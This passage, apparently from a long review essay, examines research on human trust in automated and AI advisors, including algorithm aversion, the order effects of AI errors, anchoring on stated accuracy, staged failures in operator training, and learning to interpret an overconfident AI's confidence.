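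People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. One person's guess adds almost nothing to 314 others, so the best policy was to adopt the advice completely, but participants gave it an average weight of 0.34. Experts also discounted advice. When 70 national security professionals made geopolitical and business forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than members of the public.

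The two papers conflict much less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm perform. Dietvorst and colleagues also had such a group, and in the airline experiment a small majority of it chose the model. When Logg and colleagues used the airline task without the practice forecasts, 66% of people preferred the algorithm's forecasts to their own, and 88% preferred them to another participant's. Together, the experiments suggest the pattern Dzindolet found with the slides, in which trust starts high and falls when people see errors.

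Some evidence goes against the second half of that pattern. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, Schultze and Darrah point out that few experiments in which people revise an estimate after advice have found aversion to algorithms, and that those few have methodological problems. Participants in such experiments may seldom learn that the algorithm is good but imperfect, so Schultze and Darrah designed a preregistered study to make aversion as likely as possible. They found appreciation instead. One possible reason is that revising an estimate lets people take some of the advice and keep some of their own view. In the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, people had to choose between the two, which would turn a slight loss of confidence in the algorithm into a complete rejection.

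Two large meta-analyses also reach different averages. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found mild resistance to AI among consumers, with an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. They argue that the resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, but otherwise favoured humans.

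That condition fits the experiments here quite well, since finding soldiers and ranking states call for no personal treatment. Admissions are less clear, because participants in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans better than the model at treating each student individually, though they did not rate themselves better at treating each state individually. However, both meta-analyses concern whether people prefer AI or humans, and whichever they prefer, that doesn't show how much trust an error destroys.

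### Testing the perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and several colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema in 2002 to explain why people who expected so much of the detector rejected it so quickly. The schema combines a belief that machines almost never err with a harsh judgement of any machine that does. It implies that people should expect more of machines than of humans and forgive machines less, and that those with the highest expectations should be the most disappointed.

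The students' forecasts of 14 and 46 errors support the first implication, as do the forecasts of 30 and 17 correct states. But the human in these comparisons was always an amateur. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge simulated X-ray images with help that supposedly came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, the AI system next and the novice least. The researchers concluded that people hold an imperfect automation schema. Put more simply, people expect a machine to do better than a beginner but worse than a specialist, which is often a reasonable guess.

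It is less clear whether people are harsher on machines than on humans. In four experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model every time, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only once, when the human was somebody else. In that experiment, confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 among people who saw only its results, and confidence in the human fell from 3.11 to 2.79 among people who saw only the human's. The second drop is not much smaller than the first, although the human had made somewhat larger errors. Much of the apparent leniency towards humans may have arisen because participants were judging themselves in the other three experiments.

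Rieger and colleagues later also found that people forgave an AI system's failures about as readily as those of an expert or a novice. Müller-Trede and colleagues found that people avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same mistake. They also directly replicated an influential earlier study, and the results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the algorithm aversion in that study too.

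Testing the third implication requires a measure of how strongly each person holds the schema. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, wrote a questionnaire with one scale for high expectations and another for all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. The two scales correlated only weakly. All-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after an aid made errors, but high expectations did not. Lyons and Guznov (2019), in *Individual Differences in Human–Machine Trust*, found that the high-expectations scale was more useful for predicting how much people trusted a machine. The two halves of the schema therefore seem to be separate traits.

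Blatant errors explain much of what the schema was meant to explain, so we need not assume that people hold machines to a special standard. Where people do treat machines differently, it may be because they expect machines not to improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithms that have erred because they assume, often wrongly, that an algorithm cannot learn from its mistakes as a person can. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments likewise rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Somebody who believes this may dismiss a colleague's error as a lapse but expect a machine to keep repeating it. Reich and colleagues found that aversion decreased when they drew attention to an algorithm's ability to learn. This remedy also needs care, because it would raise trust in an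 algorithm whether or not its performance had improved.

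## Does it matter whether an AI's errors come early or late?

The people who looked for soldiers and forecast airline traffic lost trust in a machine after seeing it make mistakes. An early mistake might reduce trust more than a late one, because a person's first impression of an advisor can shape how they interpret everything it does afterwards. Psychologists call any influence of sequence on judgement an order effect. People give too much weight to early information in a primacy effect and to late information in a recency effect.

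### A search tool for cooking videos

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave 116 university students a tool for searching 30 videos of people cooking. The students had to decide whether the kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". They chose an action, an object and a location, and an image-recognition model sorted the videos by whether it had found that activity. They could also open any video to check.

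The model recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on its strengths and four on its weaknesses, with an attention check in the middle. About half the students started with the rules that depended on its strengths and the rest started with the other four, so everyone judged the same rules with the same tool. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the parts of the video behind each result and the model's confidence.

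Among the 110 students who passed the attention check, those who saw the AI's strengths first misjudged significantly more rules. The published statistics imply a difference of about half a standard deviation, but with a sample of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations. The explanations did not significantly affect how many errors the students made.

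The students then estimated how accurately the tool detected various items. Those who had seen its weaknesses first underestimated its accuracy on the items it recognised well, and they were less sure of their estimates. The two groups did not differ significantly on the items it recognised badly. Nourani and colleagues suspect that both groups missed many of the weaknesses, because finding a video the tool had wrongly left out usually meant searching the longer of the two lists.

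They conclude that seeing the tool's strengths first gave students a better mental model, but this applies only to the students' estimates of those strengths. When students had to predict whether the tool would match particular images to a search, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the order made no significant difference. Explanations made them more confident in these predictions but no more accurate.

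The researchers attribute the extra errors to automation bias. This is an inference, because they did not measure how often students accepted a wrong result, and the order did not affect how many searches students made. Fatigue may also explain the errors, since the students who met the strengths first reached the harder rules at the end of a 20-minute task. The tool was also weak on half the rules, so students had a lot to gain from being sceptical. If it had failed on only one rule in twenty, underrating it might have hurt students more than it helped.

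### Blurred faces

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, doubted that these results applied to people who correct an AI's output as they go. In their first experiment, 359 people saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box where a fictitious model had supposedly located a face. They had six seconds to confirm each box or drag it elsewhere. The boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

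The order of the errors made very little difference. Participants' boxes covered 75% to 76% of the face on average in all three groups, and ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical. The clearest effect appeared when the model put the box in the wrong place on a difficult photograph. In those cases, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

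That difference is larger than it looks, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face. Someone who moved every wrong box exactly onto the face would still overlap the model's boxes by 12.5% on average. Early errors reduced undue agreement, meaning the overlap above that 12.5%, by roughly two fifths. On easy photographs the overlap was 13% to 15% in every group, so people corrected nearly all the errors and their order could make almost no difference. Even on the difficult photographs, agreeing less with the model did not make people detectably better at finding the face.

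The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and people's agreement with it differed accordingly. The experimenters then told everyone that they were updating the model with users' corrections. In the second session, all three groups saw the same photographs, the model was right 60% of the time, and agreement was 61% to 63% in each group. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear of an update. But every group heard the announcement, so the new photographs alone may explain the result.

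### Why the two studies differ

The most convincing explanation is that checking took more effort in the kitchen task. In the photograph task, everything people needed to judge the model's box was on the screen, and they had to respond to every photograph. In the kitchen task, students had to open a video to check, and they chose which ones to open. A good first impression can reduce checking only when checking is optional, as it was for the officers of the Royal Majesty.

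The effect of timing may also depend on how much control users have. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments in which a substantial early error persistently reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. When users had more control over how to use the predictions, timing had no significant effect. People in the face experiments could put the box wherever they liked, whereas the students could not correct the search tool. But the students could ignore it, so the difference in control is only one of degree.

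First impressions were also less distinct in the face experiments. Participants whose model began at 40% accuracy still saw several correct boxes among the first ten, while the kitchen experiment grouped its rules into blocks that showed the tool at its best or its worst. Finally, the kitchen result is based on a few yes-or-no judgements per student, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

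Familiarity with the subject probably does not explain the gap, because most people know something about both cooking and faces. Familiarity did matter in an earlier experiment that Nourani and colleagues describe, where a bad first impression reduced trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw.

### Automation that improves or deteriorates

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, changed an advisor's reliability gradually. Over 300 trials, people judged which colour dominated an image, with help from an automated recommendation. The recommendations went from 50% correct (chance level) to 100% for one group, and from 100% to 50% for another. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose too.

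The participants received no feedback on their answers. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* points out that people who did not assess the automation for themselves would have had no idea it was improving. They could only notice how often it agreed with them. Someone who gets 65% of the images right unaided would agree with a coin-tossing advisor 50% of the time and with a perfect one 65% of the time, a small change to notice over 300 trials. With an advisor that starts at 70% accuracy, agreement rises only from 56% to 65%, which is even harder to notice, yet trust rose. The low starting point therefore seems to have mattered in itself, although this comparison is between two separate experiments.

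Two follow-up studies with 80 people each had more mixed results. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, again gave no feedback, but participants answered before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. Trust stayed level and did not differ between the improving and deteriorating groups, but reliance changed. When the advisor disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it deteriorated. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant by itself.

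People could behave this way without noticing any change in the advisor. A perfect advisor disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers and so more willing to give them up.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed people the correct answer after every trial. Trust did not follow reliability as they had expected. The group that began with perfect recommendations trusted the advisor more throughout, and the gap did not close significantly even as that group's recommendations became no better than coin tosses and the other group's became perfect. The first group's accuracy also followed the advisor's reliability more closely, which suggests that this group relied on the advisor more.

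This is the most direct evidence here that a first impression can survive outcome feedback, but it is not strong. The statistical test has 452 degrees of freedom for 80 people, so the analysis seems to have treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result. Trust in an advisor that improved from 50% to 100% fell in one of the three studies and stayed level in the other two.

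### One serious mistake at the end

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found a recency effect in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or somewhere in between. An earlier group of 117 people had helped sort these mistakes into severe and mild.

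Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Across both kinds of mistake, trust averaged 3.01 when mistakes came at the end and 3.11 when they came at the beginning, a very small difference. The comparisons between individual groups were significant only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistakes, the effect of timing only just remained significant.

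These results are consistent with the finding that early errors have more lasting effects. People rated the AI after the last image, when a late mistake was still fresh and the AI had had no chance to make up for it. If the effect of a late error is temporary, as Kim and colleagues found, it would have been near its strongest at that point. People who saw the mistake first then saw 13 correct classifications, which gave their trust time to recover. One moderator wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". In the military setting, though, people who saw a severe mistake first tended to remain cautious. The experiment measured only ratings, so it does not show whether anyone would have relied on the AI less.

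### Stated accuracy as an anchor

People often form a first impression of an advisor before it has done anything, because somebody has told them how good it is. This impression can act as an anchor, a starting value that people adjust too little when they make a judgement. For example, somebody who hears that an advisor is 85% accurate may not lower that estimate enough as errors appear.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, when its true accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on the test data. The anchor they studied was the model's prediction in each case, which people saw before deciding. They describe a decision between two answers with a formula that, with equal starting odds, reduces to

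odds = (strength of own evidence)^α × (strength of the AI's prediction)^β.

A rational person has α = β = 1. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1, so the prediction counts for too much.

The formula can also show how an inflated accuracy figure affects reliance. If a model is equally accurate for both answers, its prediction should multiply the odds by its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. This ratio is 5.7 at the stated accuracy of 85% and 2.0 at the true accuracy of 66.5%. A person whose own evidence favours the opposite answer by 3 to 1 should therefore follow the model if they believe the stated figure, but override it if they know the true one. A rational person who believed the 85% would behave like someone who knew the true accuracy but had a β of about 2.5. Careful reasoning would not remove this kind of over-reliance, because it comes from false information.

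Users can correct the figure through experience, but slowly. A rational user who thought 85% and 66.5% equally likely would need about 28 cases with feedback, on average, before the odds reached 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. Without feedback, users may never correct it. Rastogi and colleagues cite work by Springer and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm they had heard was accurate, although its predictions were random. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, describes a speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues in which both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust.

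Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to decide but kept the stated accuracy at 85%, so their experiments do not measure how much that figure contributed. They found that extra time helped people move away from the model's prediction when they needed to. In a second experiment, they gave people more time on cases where the model had low confidence and told them about its confidence. This improved selectivity by helping people reject the model's wrong low-confidence predictions, but overall accuracy was roughly the same as under the other ways of allocating time.

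### Telling people about an AI's limits

If a flattering introduction can mislead people, a frank one might help them. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looked for skin cancer in photographs. For each of 15 cases, people saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. They rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates. Beforehand, each person received one of five introductions:

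| Introduction | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result |

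People who saw the demonstration of the AI's limits rated their trust during the task at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among those with low information. They may have appreciated the candour, or been reassured by receiving more information. The second explanation fits slightly better, because their trust did not differ significantly from that of the full-disclosure group, who had seen the same examples without the demonstration. Whether people saw positive or negative examples also made no significant difference.

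Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust ratings with several measures of the AI's performance and concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, the set of cases accounted for 30.6% of the variation in the distance between people's trust during the task and these measures, and the introduction for another 3.2%. But part of that difference comes from the method, because some of the measures, such as the accuracy a person had experienced, differed between sets of cases. The distance would therefore have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The cases and the introduction had nearly equal influence on the trust ratings themselves, accounting for 6.4% and 5.4% of the variation.

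The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they based this conclusion on changes in trust ratings because their statistical models of calibration over time did not work. Participants also made no medical decisions, so the study cannot show whether any of the introductions would have made them more selective.

### How strong and how lasting

First impressions seem to have a moderate effect when people must make an effort to find an AI's errors, and little effect when they can check every answer at a glance. The effect of half a standard deviation in the kitchen study is probably nearer the upper end of what to expect. These effects mainly concern how much people trust or rely on an advisor overall. There is no good evidence that seeing errors early teaches people to recognise which answers are wrong, and the students who saw the tool's weaknesses first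 were no better at predicting what it would do.

How long an impression lasts seems to depend on whether people have a reason to revise it. Differences in agreement disappeared after 40 more photographs and news of an update, but differences in trust persisted through 300 trials in which the advisor changed gradually and nobody mentioned it. It may therefore help to announce clearly that an advisor has improved, provided that it really has. These studies don't show whether an impression lasts for days or weeks. The kitchen task took about 20 minutes, the military and social media experiment about 14, and the skin-cancer study about 34.

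## Plant operators who met failures in training

If an early error can leave a lasting impression, staging a failure during training might have a lasting benefit. Psychologists have tested this on students running simulated plants. In the main experiments, they warned every trainee that the automated aid could fail, but showed only some of them a failure.

### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how operators' trust changed as they ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could switch each of the plant's three automatic controllers to manual control. Some faults affected a single trial and others continued from trial to trial. Lee's dissertation on four experiments with this plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), found that both kinds of fault affected trust over several trials.

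Lee and Moray described this with an equation of the following form:

T(t) = φT(t−1) + a₁P(t) + a₂P(t−1) + b₁F(t) + b₂F(t−1) + e(t).

T(t) is the operator's trust on trial *t*, P(t) is how well the plant performed on that trial, and F(t) is the size of any fault. t−1 refers to the previous trial. φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. The *a* and *b* terms are the weights of performance and faults, and e(t) is random variation. Because faults have their own terms, a fault can lower trust even when the operator works around it and the plant's output is unaffected.

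In an invented example, φ is 0.6 and a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale. Leaving aside the other terms, trust will still be down 1.2 points on the next trial, 0.7 on the one after and 0.4 on the one after that. If the fault continues on every trial, the losses add up, and trust eventually settles 5 points lower. The example shows why a brief fault can affect trust after the machine is working again, and why a continuing fault lowers trust gradually.

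Lee and Moray proposed that operators decide whether to use the automation by comparing their trust in the controller with their confidence in running the plant by hand. An operator who rates the controller 8 and themselves 5 would keep it on even if a fault lowered its rating to 6. Operators also seldom switched between manual and automatic control, and each had a bias towards one or the other, which Lee found to match their general attitude to automation. A model combining trust, self-confidence and these biases fitted operators' behaviour well, but probably partly because they switched so rarely that their last choice was a good predictor of their next one.

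Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray reported the same relationship in 1996, along with a strong correlation between trusting the automation and using it.

Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops has held up less well. They concluded that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Several of the same researchers considered this a failed replication and followed it up in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022). If dependability matters this much, trainees' trust should depend more on what they see a machine do than on what a trainer says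 about it.

### Constant reliability

Researchers call checking or monitoring a machine too little complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that operators with several tasks to do were more prone to complacency, and missed more of the automation's failures, when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

Constant reliability may lead operators to expect that nothing will go wrong. After a long quiet spell, each uneventful minute seems to confirm that checking is unnecessary, although the next failure is as likely as ever. When reliability varies, a quiet spell is a poorer guide to the next few minutes, and each bad spell reminds operators what a failure looks like. Variation also bunches failures together, so an operator who has just caught one is already paying attention when the next occurs. That would increase the number of failures caught even if the operator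 were no more watchful overall.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training with staged failures is a partial exception to their claim that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

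### A life-support system with a fallible aid

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested staged failures with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system controls oxygen, temperature and other conditions in the cabin, and sometimes a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The trainee can order the repair immediately or first check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Trainees also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

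The researchers measured complacency from the trainees' clicks. For each fault, they worked out which readings were needed to verify the diagnosis, then calculated the share of those readings that the trainee opened before ordering a repair. A trainee who opened two of the four readings needed would score 0.5.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), all 24 trainees were told that the aid could fail, but only some received wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did not checked later diagnoses less thoroughly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five trainees (21%) followed it, and most of them had checked too little. This connects poor checking with bad decisions, but five people are too few to show whether experiencing failures in training improved the trainees' decisions.

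Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students, all of whom received the warning. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many students followed it.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
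|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Warning and an earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

By an exact test on the totals, chance alone would produce so large a difference just under 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could do with repeating. The researchers had expected people to become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but found no significant effect.

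The researchers tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Among students who had not yet seen a failure, trust rose at first, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among those who had seen a failure at the start, trust fell immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. It fell again after the second failure, but by less.

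Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group, and the difference persisted even as their trust returned. Given Lee's finding about monitoring, one would expect them to check less as they regained trust in the machine. They apparently kept checking for some other reason, perhaps because it had become a habit or because they now saw it as part of the job.

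Continuing to check was also reasonable. Suppose a student takes the warning to mean that one diagnosis in 50 will be wrong, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had watched 50 diagnoses. If the next one is wrong, their estimate rises to 2 in 51. After 20 correct diagnoses it is still 2 in 71, or 2.8%, compared with 1 in 70, or 1.4%, if they had not seen the failure. A single early failure should therefore affect a person's estimate for a long time, even if they feel comfortable with the aid again.

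A gap of five percentage points in checking can matter because one missing reading can spoil a whole check. If a diagnosis requires three readings and a person has a 92% chance of opening each one, independently of the others, 22% of their checks will be incomplete. At 97.4%, 8% will be. The more thorough students did not take detectably longer to decide.

Checking more also helps people be more selective in this task, because a trained person can tell from a full set of readings whether the diagnosis is right. Careful checking need not lead people to reject good advice. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, students using the aid repaired nearly every fault that it had diagnosed correctly.

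### Looking without seeing

People can also follow a wrong diagnosis after checking it completely. In that earlier experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair they automated, and 14 worked without it. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Between 36% and 50% of the students with each version followed it, and the differences between versions were not significant. Only one of the 14 students without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

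Even so, the aid prevented more wrong diagnoses than it caused. Students without it misdiagnosed about 9% of the other 18 faults, or 1.6 each on average, while students with it misdiagnosed almost none. The aid's wrong diagnosis at the end led them to make an average of 0.4 errors each. Whether the aid is better overall depends on how serious each error would be.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in, much as people can look straight at an object and fail to notice it.

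To test this, the researchers stopped the simulation in the 88-person experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had accepted it, six had not fully checked the readings, four had opened them all but could not correctly report them, and one knew that they contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall everything they had checked.

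Three of the students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal. It was much lower, but it would have been normal if the aid had been right. Similarly, the chief officer of the Royal Majesty mistook one buoy for the one he expected to see. The students may have misread the gauge, or they may have filled in the answer from the diagnosis when questioned, and a memory test cannot show which. Either way, they had checked the gauge, so reminding them to check would have done little good.

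### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

An aid can fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by missing a fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether practice with missed faults would also protect people against wrong diagnoses. They used the same kind of life-support simulation, and their final analysis included 23 engineering students.

The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Ten faults occurred during training. For half the students, the aid missed two of the faults, and the experimenters told these students how many faults they had detected to make sure they knew about the misses. The aid caught all ten for the other half. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled most faults correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed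 the fourteenth.

Practice with missed alarms helped students catch them later. When the aid raised no alarm, students with this practice opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had received only the warning. The first missed alarm was overlooked by 18% of the students with practice and 80% of the others.

By the second missed alarm, the advantage had gone (18% and 22%) because the students who had received only the warning had caught up. One failure during the task seems to have taught them what the others had learned in training. Staging a failure therefore helped mainly by letting people make their first mistake when it did no harm, which matters considerably on a real spacecraft.

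Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. At the fourteenth fault, 74% of the students followed the wrong advice, with nearly equal proportions in each group. Those who followed it had opened 49% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the error.

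The groups checked similarly over the first nine faults, which is better evidence that the practice did not carry over than the result at the fourteenth. By then, the aid had missed two alarms for everyone, so the groups no longer differed so clearly in experience. Even so, most students followed the wrong diagnosis soon after the aid had failed in another way. Bahner and colleagues describe earlier work that found a similar limit in the opposite direction. Trainees who had received wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but did not look at the gauges more often when the aid was silent.

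Bahner and colleagues regard this as a welcome sign that people can judge an aid's functions separately, which Lee and See call high functional specificity. That interpretation is generous. A missed alarm may well be weak evidence about the quality of an aid's diagnoses, so the students may have been right not to distrust the diagnoses because of one. But they still trusted the diagnoses too much, since they skipped about 40% of the relevant readings after being told that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

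The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar gap in their experience, because the brief GPS failures they had seen had not prepared them for a silent one. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of each of an aid's functions. That is sensible for an aid with an alarm and a diagnosis, but harder to do for one that can fail in ways its trainers have not thought of.

### What a warning leaves undone

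Every student with an aid received a warning, so these experiments cannot show how much a warning achieves by itself. In the 88-person experiment, trust was already fairly high after training, despite the warning. Most students checked a good deal, as the warning had told them to, but many still overlooked a missed alarm or followed a wrong diagnosis.

Seeing a failure in training lowered participants' trust for a while. They also checked the function that had failed more often, for as long as the researchers measured this, and made fewer errors when it failed again. But two of the 44 students who had seen a wrong diagnosis followed another one soon afterwards, so Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training does not prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate.

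Experiencing a failure may work better than being warned about one, partly because of its emotional effect. Missing a failure may show people that their own checking is not good enough, which a warning about the machine does not. A staged failure is also more informative than the warnings in these experiments, because the student sees which function failed and what the readings look like when it does.

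A detailed description might supply some of that information without a staged failure. The students received only a general warning, so the experiments compare a specific experience with a vague statement. A fairer test would include a group who read exactly how a wrong diagnosis arises and which readings would expose it. If that group did as well as the students who had met a failure, trainers could use the description instead of staging failures.

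It is also unclear how often trainers would need to repeat a staged failure. The longest sessions in the 88-person experiment lasted about two hours, but Manzey and colleagues point out that people at work develop their habits with automation over months and years. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee raise a similar concern about studies of trust within teams, which typically last only hours or days. A plant operator might see thousands of correct diagnoses between a failure in training and the next real one, whereas the students in the 88-person experiment saw at most 20.

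## Learning to discount an overconfident AI

The aid in the life-support experiments presented wrong diagnoses the same way as right ones, so students could catch an error only by checking the gauges. Many AI systems attach a confidence figure to each answer, which could make it much easier to decide which answers to trust, but these figures are often misleading. An overconfident AI is right less often than its stated confidence implies, and an underconfident one is right more often. People could still benefit from such a figure if they learned from experience how to interpret it.

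### Fifty trials with instant feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was correct, immediately learned whether their judgment was right, and earned a cent if it was. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. The experimenters had set the AI to be right half the time, and its stated confidence was the only clue to when it was right.

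Each person worked with one of four versions of the AI. The typical confidence figures in the table are calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
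| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to accept answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more and reject the rest, which would have made about 97% of judgements correct. At first, people's judgements were barely better than chance because they accepted 62% of the wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 92% of the right answers and only 19% of the wrong ones.

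This is strong evidence that feedback can make people more selective about when they trust an AI. The AI was right half the time, so anyone who always or never trusted it would have scored 50%. Trusting it more or less overall could not have raised anyone's score.

### How one error changes trust

Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people turn the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own estimate of its chance of being right, *v*:

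log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

The expression on the left is the log-odds of *v*. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers a person's estimate regardless of the AI's confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much the AI's stated confidence affects that estimate. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 accepts the stated confidence as it is, one with *w* = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a reason to doubt the AI.

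After each trial, the person compares their estimate with what happened. The prediction error is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and 0 − *v* if it was wrong. Both beliefs then change in proportion to that error:

new *b* = *b* + learning rate × error

new *w* = *w* + learning rate × error × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

According to the fitted model, the average person started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. If the AI states 90% confidence, the log-odds of *v* are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, so the person thinks the AI has about an 89% chance of being right. Suppose the AI is wrong and both learning rates are 0.18, a value in the middle of the range Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model. The error is −0.892, so *b* falls to 0.439 and *w* to 0.337. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the person will think it has only a 76.5% chance of being right.

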